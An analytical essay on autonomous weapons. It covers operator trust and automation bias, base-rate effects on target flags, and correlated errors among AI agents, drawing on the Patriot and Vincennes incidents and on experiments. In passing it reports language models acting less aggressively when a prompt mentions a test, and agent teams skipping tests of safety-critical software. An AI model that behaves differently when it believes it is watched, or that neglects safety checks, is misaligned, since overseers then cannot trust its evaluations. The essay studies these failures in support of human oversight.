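A system that performs well on one terrain can do worse on another. In *WARBENCH*, the quality of Claude Opus 4.6's tactical decisions fell from 0.94 out of 1 in open country to 0.80 in cities. The enemy can also change tactics, perhaps by hiding launchers under farm tarpaulins, and the software may then start to treat tarpaulins as suspicious. CSIS notes that recognition models need continuous updates with fresh battlefield data to stay accurate as the enemy adapts. But each update produces a version that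 nobody has tested 3,000 times, so the army has to choose between an old version with a good record against the enemy's earlier tactics and a new version with hardly any record.

Automated testing eases this dilemma for vehicles. Ukraine's drones along the front generate more than 50,000 video streams a month, and a developer could run thousands of clips through each new version of the software overnight. Someone would still have to identify the vehicles in the clips, which would show only tactics the enemy had already used. But such testing is a practical way to catch an update that makes recognition worse, and an army would have no excuse for skipping it.

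Replaying footage is much less useful for testing how a machine identifies people than how it identifies vehicles. Recordings of surrenders are scarce compared with recordings of trucks, and actors on a training ground may not behave realistically because they know that nobody will shoot them. For proportionality, testers may not agree on what counts as a failure. Three lawyers could disagree about whether to strike a launcher beside a half-empty bus, and no later discovery would show who was right. Testers can use clear cases, such as a strike on a full hospital to kill one lorry driver, to identify plainly unfit machines, but a machine that passed those tests might still handle cases like the bus badly.

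### How often soldiers get it wrong

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could be much better than a soldier's or much worse. Arkin's case for machines depends on this comparison, but nobody seems to know the soldier's rate. The public evidence is not much more precise than an article in the AI Incident Database, which observes that even GPS-guided missiles and laser-guided bombs, with people in control, have often struck the wrong places.

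Armies' own records probably understate how often their troops kill the wrong person. In the Iraq survey that Arkin used, only about half the troops said they would report a comrade for harming an innocent person.

On 29 August 2021, a US drone crew and its commanders followed a white car in Kabul for about eight hours and decided that the driver was preparing a bomb attack. He worked for an aid group, and the supposed explosives were probably water containers. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff first called it a "righteous strike", and the Pentagon admitted the error only after reporters had investigated. If journalists had been unable to reach the site, the strike might have been recorded as a success.

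Even a complete list of mistakes would not give an error rate. That requires the number of times soldiers could have fired, including when they looked at a truck and correctly left it alone, and armies rarely record those occasions. The rate would also depend on which soldiers one counted. A conscript under fire, a drone pilot with hours to watch and a targeting team with a lawyer surely err at very different rates. Supporters of autonomy tend to compare the machine with the conscript, while critics tend to compare it with the targeting team. At the town, the machine would probably replace a drone pilot who has live video and a few minutes to decide.

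Researchers have begun to compare people with language models, though not on targeting. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares their choices in geopolitical simulations. In one, the player chooses what the United States should do first in a crisis over Taiwan, with options such as sending a ship through the strait or holding exercises with allies. Drinkall writes that human and machine targeting decisions still need to be compared.

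It wouldn't be very hard to test whether software can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones as well as pilots can, at least for vehicles. An army could show trained pilots and the software the same recorded footage, give both the same time and rules, and score them against what investigators later learned about each vehicle. It could also test pilots who use the software's advice, since they may do better or worse than either alone. No army has published results from such a test, perhaps because they would embarrass somebody.

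Machines with the same error rate as people could still kill more people by mistake, because the army wants autonomous drones partly so that it can carry out many more attacks than its pilots could. If the drones attack ten times as often, they will kill about ten times as many people by mistake.

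## Can an operator's trust match the system's reliability?

The supervisor at the town can't test the software himself. He sees the word "launcher" beside a picture of a truck and has to decide how much to rely on that label. He may approve an attack on a farm truck if he relies on the software too much, or let a launcher drive away if he relies on it too little. Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability at that task, in those conditions, justifies. Good test scores don't guarantee calibrated trust, because software that classifies nearly every vehicle correctly can still be wrong about most of those it flags as targets.

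### Trust and reliance

Bonnie Muir, who studied how people supervise machines, argued in 1987 that a supervisor must learn to set his trust "to a level corresponding to" the machine's trustworthiness and then use the machine accordingly (quoted in Cancro, Pan and Foulds, *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, 2022).

In the best-known version of the idea, published in 2004, John Lee and Katrina See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do in the situation at hand. They also wanted trust to have good resolution, meaning that it should rise and fall with the machine's ability. Suppose the town's software labels 99 per cent of vehicles correctly on open road and 60 per cent under trees. A supervisor who expects it to be right 80 per cent of the time everywhere may be correct on average, but he will trust it too little on the road and too much under the trees.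 Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) report in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* that Lee and See based appropriate trust on information about a machine's purpose, process and performance, or roughly what it is for, how it works and how well it does. The supervisor can't learn any of these from the word "launcher" on a screen.

Trust is an attitude, and it doesn't always match reliance, which is behaviour. In a 1994 experiment that Mehrotra and colleagues describe, information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Conversely, a supervisor may follow software he distrusts because he has ten seconds to decide and no other view of the target. So an army can't learn much about what its operators will do by asking how much they trust the machine.

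Researchers often infer trust from behaviour instead. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, 32 people each guided many simulated aircraft to safety, and the researchers recorded whether they accepted, rejected or ignored an AI's advice. Accepting advice doesn't always show trust, since a person may already have reached the same conclusion.

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley proposed the terms "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for under-reliance. A common cause of misuse is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output unchecked. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias produces. A supervisor makes an error of commission if he attacks a farm truck because the software labelled it a launcher, and an error of omission if he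 overlooks the bus beside a real launcher because the software gave no warning.

None of this implies that armies should try to increase trust, though they often write as if they should. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), a study of British, American and Australian defence documents, argues that the language of trust helps promote military AI and pushes aside questions about whom armies will use it against and why. The criticism is fair where "trust" means getting soldiers to use the product. Calibration partly answers it, because an operator with calibrated trust in a poor system will rarely use that system. But an operator with perfectly calibrated trust in a weapon could still use it in an unjust war.

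### Predicting a weapon and trusting its values

People trust a rifle because it does the same thing every time, but they trust a comrade because they know what he cares about and expect him to act well in a situation new to both of them. In 2018 Heather Roff and David Danks argued that autonomous weapons can't earn the kind of trust people have in a rifle, because a machine that chooses its own actions in a changing battle won't be predictable enough. Soldiers would need to understand its values, beliefs and dispositions, and the usual ways of buying weapons and training crews give them no chance to. In their literature review, Cools and Maathuis found a similar division between people who see the weapon as a tool, for whom reliability and predictability are enough, and people who see it as a moral agent, who will demand more.

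Roff and Danks are right that a good record supports trust only in situations like those on record. But an army can respond by narrowing the mission until the weapon is predictable, as with the single launcher on ten minutes of empty road, instead of treating the machine as a comrade. It is also unclear how anyone would learn a machine's values except by predicting its behaviour in new cases. Chupilkin's language models became much less likely to start a war when one sentence mentioned a test, so brief experience with a model could be quite misleading.

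In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military moral decisions, participants often accepted the machine as a source of information but rejected it as a guide, without being prompted to make that distinction. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. However, these are reported attitudes, and experiments that record what people do are less reassuring.

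### When most flags are wrong

Suppose the reconnaissance drones look at 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets. The software flags 95 per cent of the lawful targets and 2 per cent of everything else.

1. It correctly flags 95 of the 100 lawful targets.
2. It wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900 objects, which makes 198 false alarms.
3. Of its 293 flags, 95 are right. That is 32 per cent.

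This last figure is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged targets that are lawful targets. The supervisor needs this number most, because he wants to know whether to believe the flag in front of him. Yet the software has classified 9,797 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 98 per cent accurate. Cancro and colleagues similarly point out that a supervisor who knows a system was right 99 times out of 100 in testing still doesn't know whether the current case is the one it gets wrong, or whether it resembles the test cases at all.

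The software does so badly here because lawful targets are rare. In the table, the software stays the same and only the number of lawful targets among the 10,000 objects changes. The last column is calculated for a supervisor who rejects 80 per cent of false alarms.

| Lawful targets | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | False alarms the supervisor approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
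| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% | 36 |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% | 40 |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 200 | 5% | 40 |

In the original example, a supervisor who rejects 80 per cent of false alarms catches 158 mistakes and lets about 40 through. Even if he approves every correct flag, about three in ten of the attacks he authorises are wrong. To reduce that to one in twenty with the same supervisor, engineers would have to cut the software's false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.25 per cent.

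These figures are invented, and an army could do better. Other intelligence might narrow the search to a depot where half the vehicles are launchers, which would move the mission to the top row. A second drone could take another look, though that helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. The table still gives a strong reason to limit where such software operates. An operator who learned to trust it at the front, where 98 per cent of its flags were right, would trust the same software far too much on his first day at the town.

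### The Patriot shootdowns

The crews of the American Patriot air-defence system faced an extreme version of this problem in Iraq in 2003. In 30 days they engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. About 60 Patriot units were watching, so they may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If one observation in a million led to a shootdown, three million observations would lead to three shootdowns.

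The board judged missile defence a success overall. The crews almost certainly stopped all nine missiles, but two of their 11 engagements shot down allied aircraft, killing three people.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because of a power fault that the Tornado's crew could not see. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

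The British inquiry found many contributing causes. Programmers had given Patriot very broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, based on missiles found worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The unit's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Training had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command's investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed its procedures.

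Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that they could check again before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this failed. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for over 35 years and led a study of the shootdowns. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode, where readying a launcher made it fire. The interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F-18 instead, and destroyed it.

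The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls: the electronic identification system performed very poorly, units shared too little information, and Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator oversight and control. Hawley blames the Army's naive trust in Patriot after its apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army had since cut training and used less experienced crews. Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper.

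These cases are imperfect examples of automation bias, though many writers use them to illustrate it. The crew that fired on the Tornado had few facts that contradicted the display, and an operator with perfectly calibrated trust might have fired too. The officer in the F-18 case mainly misunderstood what the machine was about to do, rather than trusting it too much. The Army's trust is easier to fault, because the Army had years to find out how the system behaved among friendly aircraft.

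After the second shootdown, trust in Patriot gave way to distrust. The Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Fortunately, no more missiles came. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so Hawley thinks the restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat.

A culture of scepticism doesn't prevent disasters either. The US Navy trains its Aegis crews to make the decisions themselves, yet in 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita. The crew, under extreme stress, didn't take in the correct display and reported a military aircraft descending. Simply telling crews to trust machines less would therefore have helped only with Patriot, whose crews believed a wrong display.

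### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest relevant experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, identified aircraft. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten pictures of partly or wholly obscured aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each was friendly or hostile. An algorithm or a human analyst then gave advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and the person could change the answer. In control cases, no advice was given.

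People switched answers in 23 per cent of the cases where they received advice. If the advice contradicted them about half the time, they switched in somewhat under half of the disagreements. When the advice came from an algorithm, people with the least background in AI switched about 20 per cent of the time, those with a modest background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it and that more knowledge corrects this.

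That interpretation may be right, but switching isn't the same as automation bias. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers on five practice pictures, barely better than tossing a coin, even though the pictures were clear and there was no time limit. Someone that bad at the task has good reason to take advice. How often switching corrected a mistake is more useful evidence. Among people with low practice scores and little background in AI, about half of the switches made on the algorithm's advice corrected a mistake and the rest introduced one. Among low scorers with more background, nearly 70 per cent were corrections. This suggests that knowledge helped people tell good advice from bad, though the experiment didn't assign anyone to learn about AI.

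Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) raised the simulated stakes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, reminding participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight pictures for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

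| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

People who would have done fairly well alone did much worse after listening to a machine whose advice had no basis. Making the robot look and behave less like a person made little difference. In the online experiment, people changed their answers in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its advice in a text box, and in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with an expressive humanoid. Hiding a weapon's human-like features would therefore do little to prevent overtrust.

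Holbrook and colleagues caution that this was a memory game and bore no resemblance to real targeting. Participants never learned which answers had been right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was useless, and the online participants rated it as more capable than themselves. Given that belief, following the robot made sense. Their mistake was to believe it was competent without evidence. But a supervisor at the town may well be in the same position, since he may never learn what was on the truck. Participants did show some restraint. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, and less likely to change an answer that had been correct.

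Soldiers may judge better than the public when to trust an algorithm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared how 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education did on the aircraft test. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. This is encouraging, since cadets learn about AI and will soon command troops. But they were volunteers from a selective academy, they took the test later than the public did, and their training wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference. They also weren't tired or in danger, as they might be in combat.

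### Preparing operators beforehand

Hawley argues most strongly for **training on failures**. He wants crews to practise on "tough cases" until they know when to believe the system, because rote drills leave them unable to handle anything unusual. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its training and taught operators how to question the system's identifications. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. Practice on known failures probably helps operators less when they face new ones. Training was also barely longer by 2017, and the Army still moved people on before they became proficient.

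Training suits time pressure better than most methods because operators learn in advance. A crew with one minute can't study the weaknesses of its software, but it might remember that a descending aircraft can look like a missile. Training also requires superiors who will tolerate hesitation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends practice with cases where the machine is known to be wrong, and adds that overriding it must not harm anyone's career. A supervisor whose commander judges him by attacks per hour has a reason to approve a flag he doubts.

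Experience with a reliable system can also make operators check it less carefully. In a 2016 review quoted by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct flags in a row finds it hard to examine the next one properly. An Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

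Seeded test cases are meant to prevent that complacency. An army would slip known false alarms into the operator's queue and record which ones he caught. Airport security services similarly project images of imaginary weapons into X-rays of real bags. With seeding, operators keep seeing errors even when the software seldom makes any, and the army can measure how often each operator rejects false alarms. To estimate a rejection rate of around 80 per cent to within 5 percentage points, it would need about 250 seeded false alarms per operator.

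The argument for seeding is stronger than the evidence for it in targeting, where published trials are hard to find. Operators might also learn to recognise the seeds, or approve a doubtful flag because they assume it is only a test. In live operations, approving a fake target must never release a real weapon, and the F-18 case shows how easily people can lose track of which mode a launcher is in. Seeding is safer in exercises and replayed footage, which can use the same time limits as combat without taking time from real decisions.

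### Help at the moment of decision

**Stated confidence** is the quickest aid to read, but it is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the vehicles the software labels as launchers with 90 per cent confidence are launchers. Cancro and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which confidence information improved people's calibration, and a 2020 study in which it affected trust while explanations did not seem to. They note that "confidence" described how closely a case resembled the training data in the earlier study and past performance in the later one. An operator could use both, since a high score means little if the software has never seen a similar truck.

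A figure that was accurate in testing can be very wrong in the field. Suppose developers tested the town's software on footage in which half the vehicles were launchers. Its flags were right 98 per cent of the time, so they programmed the display to show 98 per cent. At the town, where one object in a hundred is a lawful target, the figure should be 32 per cent. The correction is simple if someone can estimate how common targets are, and even a rough estimate would be far better than none. The software flags 95 per cent of targets and 2 per cent of non-targets, so it is 47.5 times as likely to flag a target as a non-target. Multiplying that by the odds before the flag, 1 to 99, gives odds of about 0.48 to 1, or 32 per cent.

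People may not respond strongly enough even to good information. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, describing the algorithm as extensively tested rather than still in testing raised switching by less than two percentage points. Mehrotra and colleagues report a 2008 study of an aid for identifying friends and enemies in combat, in which people who knew the aid's reliability relied on it more than people who didn't. The information affected their behaviour, but relying more on the aid is an improvement only when it is reliable enough to justify that. Still, a calibrated number is the best candidate for conveying reliability when the operator has only seconds.

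**Explanations** have a weaker record. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept an AI's recommendations more often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. People were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The same could happen at the town. If the display highlights long tubes on the back of the truck, the supervisor might agree that they are tubes without checking, as he needs to, whether they are pipes.

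Explanations also take time to read and check, so they are poorly suited to urgent decisions. They could be much more useful before the mission. If test engineers saw that the software always based its judgement on the dirt track under the truck, they could withdraw or retrain it before anybody relied on it.

One way to reduce overtrust may be to make the operator commit to a judgement before he sees the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think harder reduced overtrust. They suggest giving people time to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. But participants in their own experiments answered first, and most still gave way when the robot disagreed. Committing to an answer evidently isn't enough if people can abandon it without consequence.

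Withholding the machine's answer may work better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence items, and the AI got 46 right and 76 wrong. People who saw its two leading answers did much better than unaided people on the 46 but gained nothing meaningful on the 76. On those, they adopted wrong answers more often than not. People who answered smaller parts of the problem, without seeing the AI's answers, didn't show this pattern. The supervisor could likewise answer "Are those tubes joined to the truck?" and "Is anyone standing near it?" with the label hidden. If his answers conflicted with the label, the rules could require another look instead of letting him simply change his mind.

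This takes longer than a glance at a number. It is realistic for a truck that will be on the road for several minutes, but not for an incoming missile. With a minute, a crew might manage one well-chosen question. In practice, people in a hurry tend to drop such checks. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, found that under time pressure participants put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. Some knew that they were checking less and thought it was worthwhile, rather than trusting the AI blindly. Others hadn't noticed at the time.

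### Comparing acceptance of right and wrong advice

An army can test whether any of these methods works by measuring both how often operators accept the machine's correct flags and how often they accept its false alarms. Either rate alone can mislead. The table applies four styles of supervision to the 293 flags from the town.

| Supervisor | Correct flags approved (of 95) | False alarms approved (of 198) | Share of approved attacks that are right |
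|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Rejects 80% of flags at random | 19 | 40 | 32% |
| Rejects 80% of false alarms and no correct flags | 95 | 40 | 71% |
| Rejects 95% of false alarms and 20% of correct flags | 76 | 10 | 88% |

The supervisor in the second row catches as many false alarms as the one in the third, but only because he rejects almost everything. A report that he "overrides the machine 80 per cent of the time" would make him look admirably independent. He approves fewer wrong attacks than someone who approves everything, but each attack he approves is just as likely to be wrong.

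The two rates also show changes that a single accuracy score hides. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared people who judged cases with and without an AI's recommendations. Those without recommendations stayed cautious about saying yes. Those with them said yes more readily, although their overall performance didn't change, and their thresholds kept shifting as they watched the system work. In fire control, an operator who makes the same number of mistakes, but more of them by approving attacks, will kill more people who should not have been targeted.

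These measurements require known correct answers, so armies would mostly have to make them with recorded footage and seeded cases. The tests should also use the time limit of the actual mission. A supervisor who rejects 80 per cent of false alarms when he has two minutes for each may reject very few when he has ten seconds, and his score from the slower test would then give his commander too much confidence in him.

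## What changes when several agents depend on one another?

A second agent can make the first one safer by catching its mistakes, but whether it does depends on how often the two make the same mistake. Agents that share software, cameras or reports tend to make the same mistakes. Agents can also leave out the uncertainty in each other's results when they pass them on, or leave an important check to one another so that none of them does it.

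### Rechecking the 293 flags

Of the 293 objects that the town's software flagged, 95 were lawful targets and 198 were false alarms. Suppose the fire-control agent rechecks every flagged object before assigning a drone to it. Tested separately, it is exactly as good as the first agent, flagging 95 per cent of lawful targets and 2 per cent of everything else. If its errors have nothing to do with the first agent's, the recheck works very well:

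1. It passes 95 per cent of the 95 lawful targets, or about 90.
2. It passes 2 per cent of the 198 false alarms, or about 4.
3. Of the 94 flags that remain, 96 per cent are right.

But if both agents learned from the same photographs, the fire-control agent might repeat 80 per cent of the first agent's false alarms. It would then pass about 158 of them along with the 90 lawful targets. Only 36 per cent of the remaining flags would be right, compared with 32 per cent before the recheck.

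| Share of the first agent's false alarms that the second repeats | Lawful targets left | False alarms left | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 90 | 4 | 96% |
| 10% | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| 50% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 80% | 90 | 158 | 36% |
| 100% | 90 | 198 | 31% |

In the last row, the second agent makes the team slightly worse, because it rejects about five lawful targets but no false alarms. For nine in ten of the remaining flags to be right, the second agent could repeat only about 5 per cent of the first agent's mistakes.

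Testing the two agents separately would not show which row applies, because the second agent would get the same score whether its own false alarms were nearly the same 198 that the first agent raises or almost entirely different ones. To find out, an army has to run both agents on the same objects and count the mistakes they share.

The supervisor also needs to know how much a second "launcher" label should raise his confidence. After the first label, the odds that the object is a lawful target are about 1 to 2. If the second agent is independent, it is 47.5 times as likely to confirm a lawful target as to repeat a false alarm, so its agreement raises the odds to about 23 to 1. If it repeats 80 per cent of the first agent's false alarms, that ratio falls to 1.2, and its agreement hardly changes the odds.

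The supervisor learns much more when that agent disagrees than when it agrees. Only about 11 per cent of the flags it rejects are lawful targets, so a disagreement is a good reason to hold fire. A display that marks targets "confirmed by two agents" would draw his attention to agreement, the less useful result.

### Why agents share mistakes

A correlated error is a mistake that several agents make together because they share data, models or sensors. If the makers trained both agents on launchers photographed on dirt tracks, both may mislabel a farm truck on a dirt track. If the fire-control agent rechecks the same picture that the first agent saw, glare that hid the pipes from one will hide them from the other. (It may hide them from the supervisor too.)

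The best measurements of correlated errors come from language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. For a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

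Buying the two agents from different companies would help, but perhaps not much. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer over 99 per cent of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

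Adding more agents doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same answer and could outvote it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem when models estimated quantities. Averaging repeated answers from one model removed their random scatter, but averaging across models could not remove the error they shared, because different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions.

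These were text models answering written questions, many of which may have had one especially tempting wrong answer. Vehicle recognition software could share fewer mistakes, or it could share more because a truck carrying pipes resembles a launcher. An army shouldn't use the 60 per cent figure as an estimate for its drones, but it also has no reason to assume their mistakes are independent without measuring.

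Correlated errors can also distort the measurement. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that a grader inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The models that graded *WARBENCH* may have done this, though the experts' checklists should have reduced the effect.

Teams do cope well with some errors. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, gave false information to agents in six kinds of language-model team, including teams that voted, debated or worked in sequence. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When every agent received it, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. At the town, the other drones might make up for one drone with a dirty lens, but a false intelligence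 report that reached all of them would do much more damage.

A better common picture might have helped the Patriot crews in Iraq, but agents that all rely on one picture also repeat its mistakes. An army could have the second agent examine the object before it receives the first agent's label, and have them share results afterwards. This takes some time but keeps the second agent's check partly independent.

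### How doubt disappears along the chain

Errors also accumulate when agents do different jobs. Suppose a mission has eight tasks, each with a 2 per cent chance of error, and any error can ruin the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15 per cent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) describes how a central agent can limit this by checking the other agents' output. If it caught three-quarters of the errors, the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. But the central agent can't easily catch an error if the others send it only a confident label.

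*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how uncertainty is lost between agents. An agent may weigh several possibilities, but the next agent usually needs a single answer. At the town, a drone's software might label a truck "launcher" whether it puts the probability at 51 per cent or 99 per cent, and send only the label. The fusion agent then treats the label as a fact, ranks the truck first, and passes it to the fire-control agent. Each step makes the original guess look more like an established finding without adding any evidence about the truck.

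The workshop paper *Lost in Communication* tested one such handoff, in which one language model answered a question and an orchestrator relayed the reply. The researchers measured both models' uncertainty in four standard ways and found only a weak correlation between the two, even when they fixed the content of the reply. An orchestrator's confidence may therefore reflect its certainty about relaying the message, not how likely the message is to be true. A supervisor who sees only that figure could easily misread it.

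The obvious remedy is to send a confidence figure with each label. Shi and colleagues report that information about uncertainty made the receiving models less overconfident. They prefer a signal taken from the first model's internal state, which identified doubtful answers better than a confidence figure or a description in words. Their test used one small model answering quiz questions, and people can't read such a signal directly. For fire control, a plain figure that the supervisor can question may be more useful than a richer signal that only another program can use. Detailed descriptions of uncertainty also give the next agent more to process, as *LProp* (2026) notes.

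Even an accurate figure can mislead if the agents count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a drone starts from even odds and judges a truck 70 per cent likely to be a launcher. The fusion agent puts the truck on the shared map, and two other drones then report a launcher there, partly because the map already shows one. If the fusion agent treats these as three independent sightings, it cubes the odds of 7 to 3 and arrives at 93 per cent. To avoid this, each agent needs to report which camera its sighting came from and whether it had seen the earlier label.

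### When no agent checks the whole

In the town, a bus might stop beside a launcher just after the fusion agent has ranked the launcher. The reconnaissance software has labelled the launcher correctly, and the fire-control agent has assigned a suitable drone. If nobody told either agent to recheck the whole scene, both could do their own tasks properly and the attack would still kill the passengers.

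Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a similar failure in teams of language models. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, each of which wrote one part. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to favour.

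Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. An army therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

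Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders to an emergency each leave it to the others to help. The teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it if they did. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Accounting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes shrank the difference to 4 points, so these behaviours statistically explained 84 per cent of it. They explained much less of the gap on the news task.

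Having agents talk in group chats or review one another's work didn't reliably help. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe, and one coder became responsible for the system's safety, with permission to change any part. The equivalent at the town would be an agent whose only job is to look for reasons to call off an attack, with authority to stop any drone.

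Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and share something scarce. They used 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a release deadline, patients booking a full clinic, and groups arranging meals or trips. In each, they compared one coordinator acting for everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. The table shows results for one model, Claude Opus 5, when the team's agents could exchange messages.

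| Setting and measure | One coordinator | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Release deadline, share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, urgent patients booked properly when each gives all the facts in one call | 83% | 71% |
| Clinic, the same when the facts arrive over several calls | 85% | 70% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured a particular person's request about twice as often as the teams did. Across the models tested, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order in at least 94 per cent of cases, but that agent had seen it before placing the order in only 47 to 67 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that no agent could finalise an order while it had unread messages. Claude Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73 per cent of these cases, compared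 with 46 per cent when they were rerun without the rule.

More communication between agents doesn't always help. In the harder version of the clinic task, the agent responsible already had all the relevant facts in 57 per cent of the cases where Opus 5's team failed to book an urgent patient. The team did better than the coordinator once its instructions said more clearly to book patients the same day and to act on what other callers said. Opus 5's agents also did better in the clinic when they could read shared notes but couldn't message one another.

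### How far civilian tasks bear on weapons

In both the sepsis team and the team at the town, a central agent divides a job among others that pursue one goal. The agents in *Worse Together* had different users, so they are a better comparison for two brigades or two allied armies whose drones share an airspace. Both studies used language models, and an orchestrator that takes orders in plain language would probably use one too. A small recognition program aboard a drone works differently and may not have these faults.

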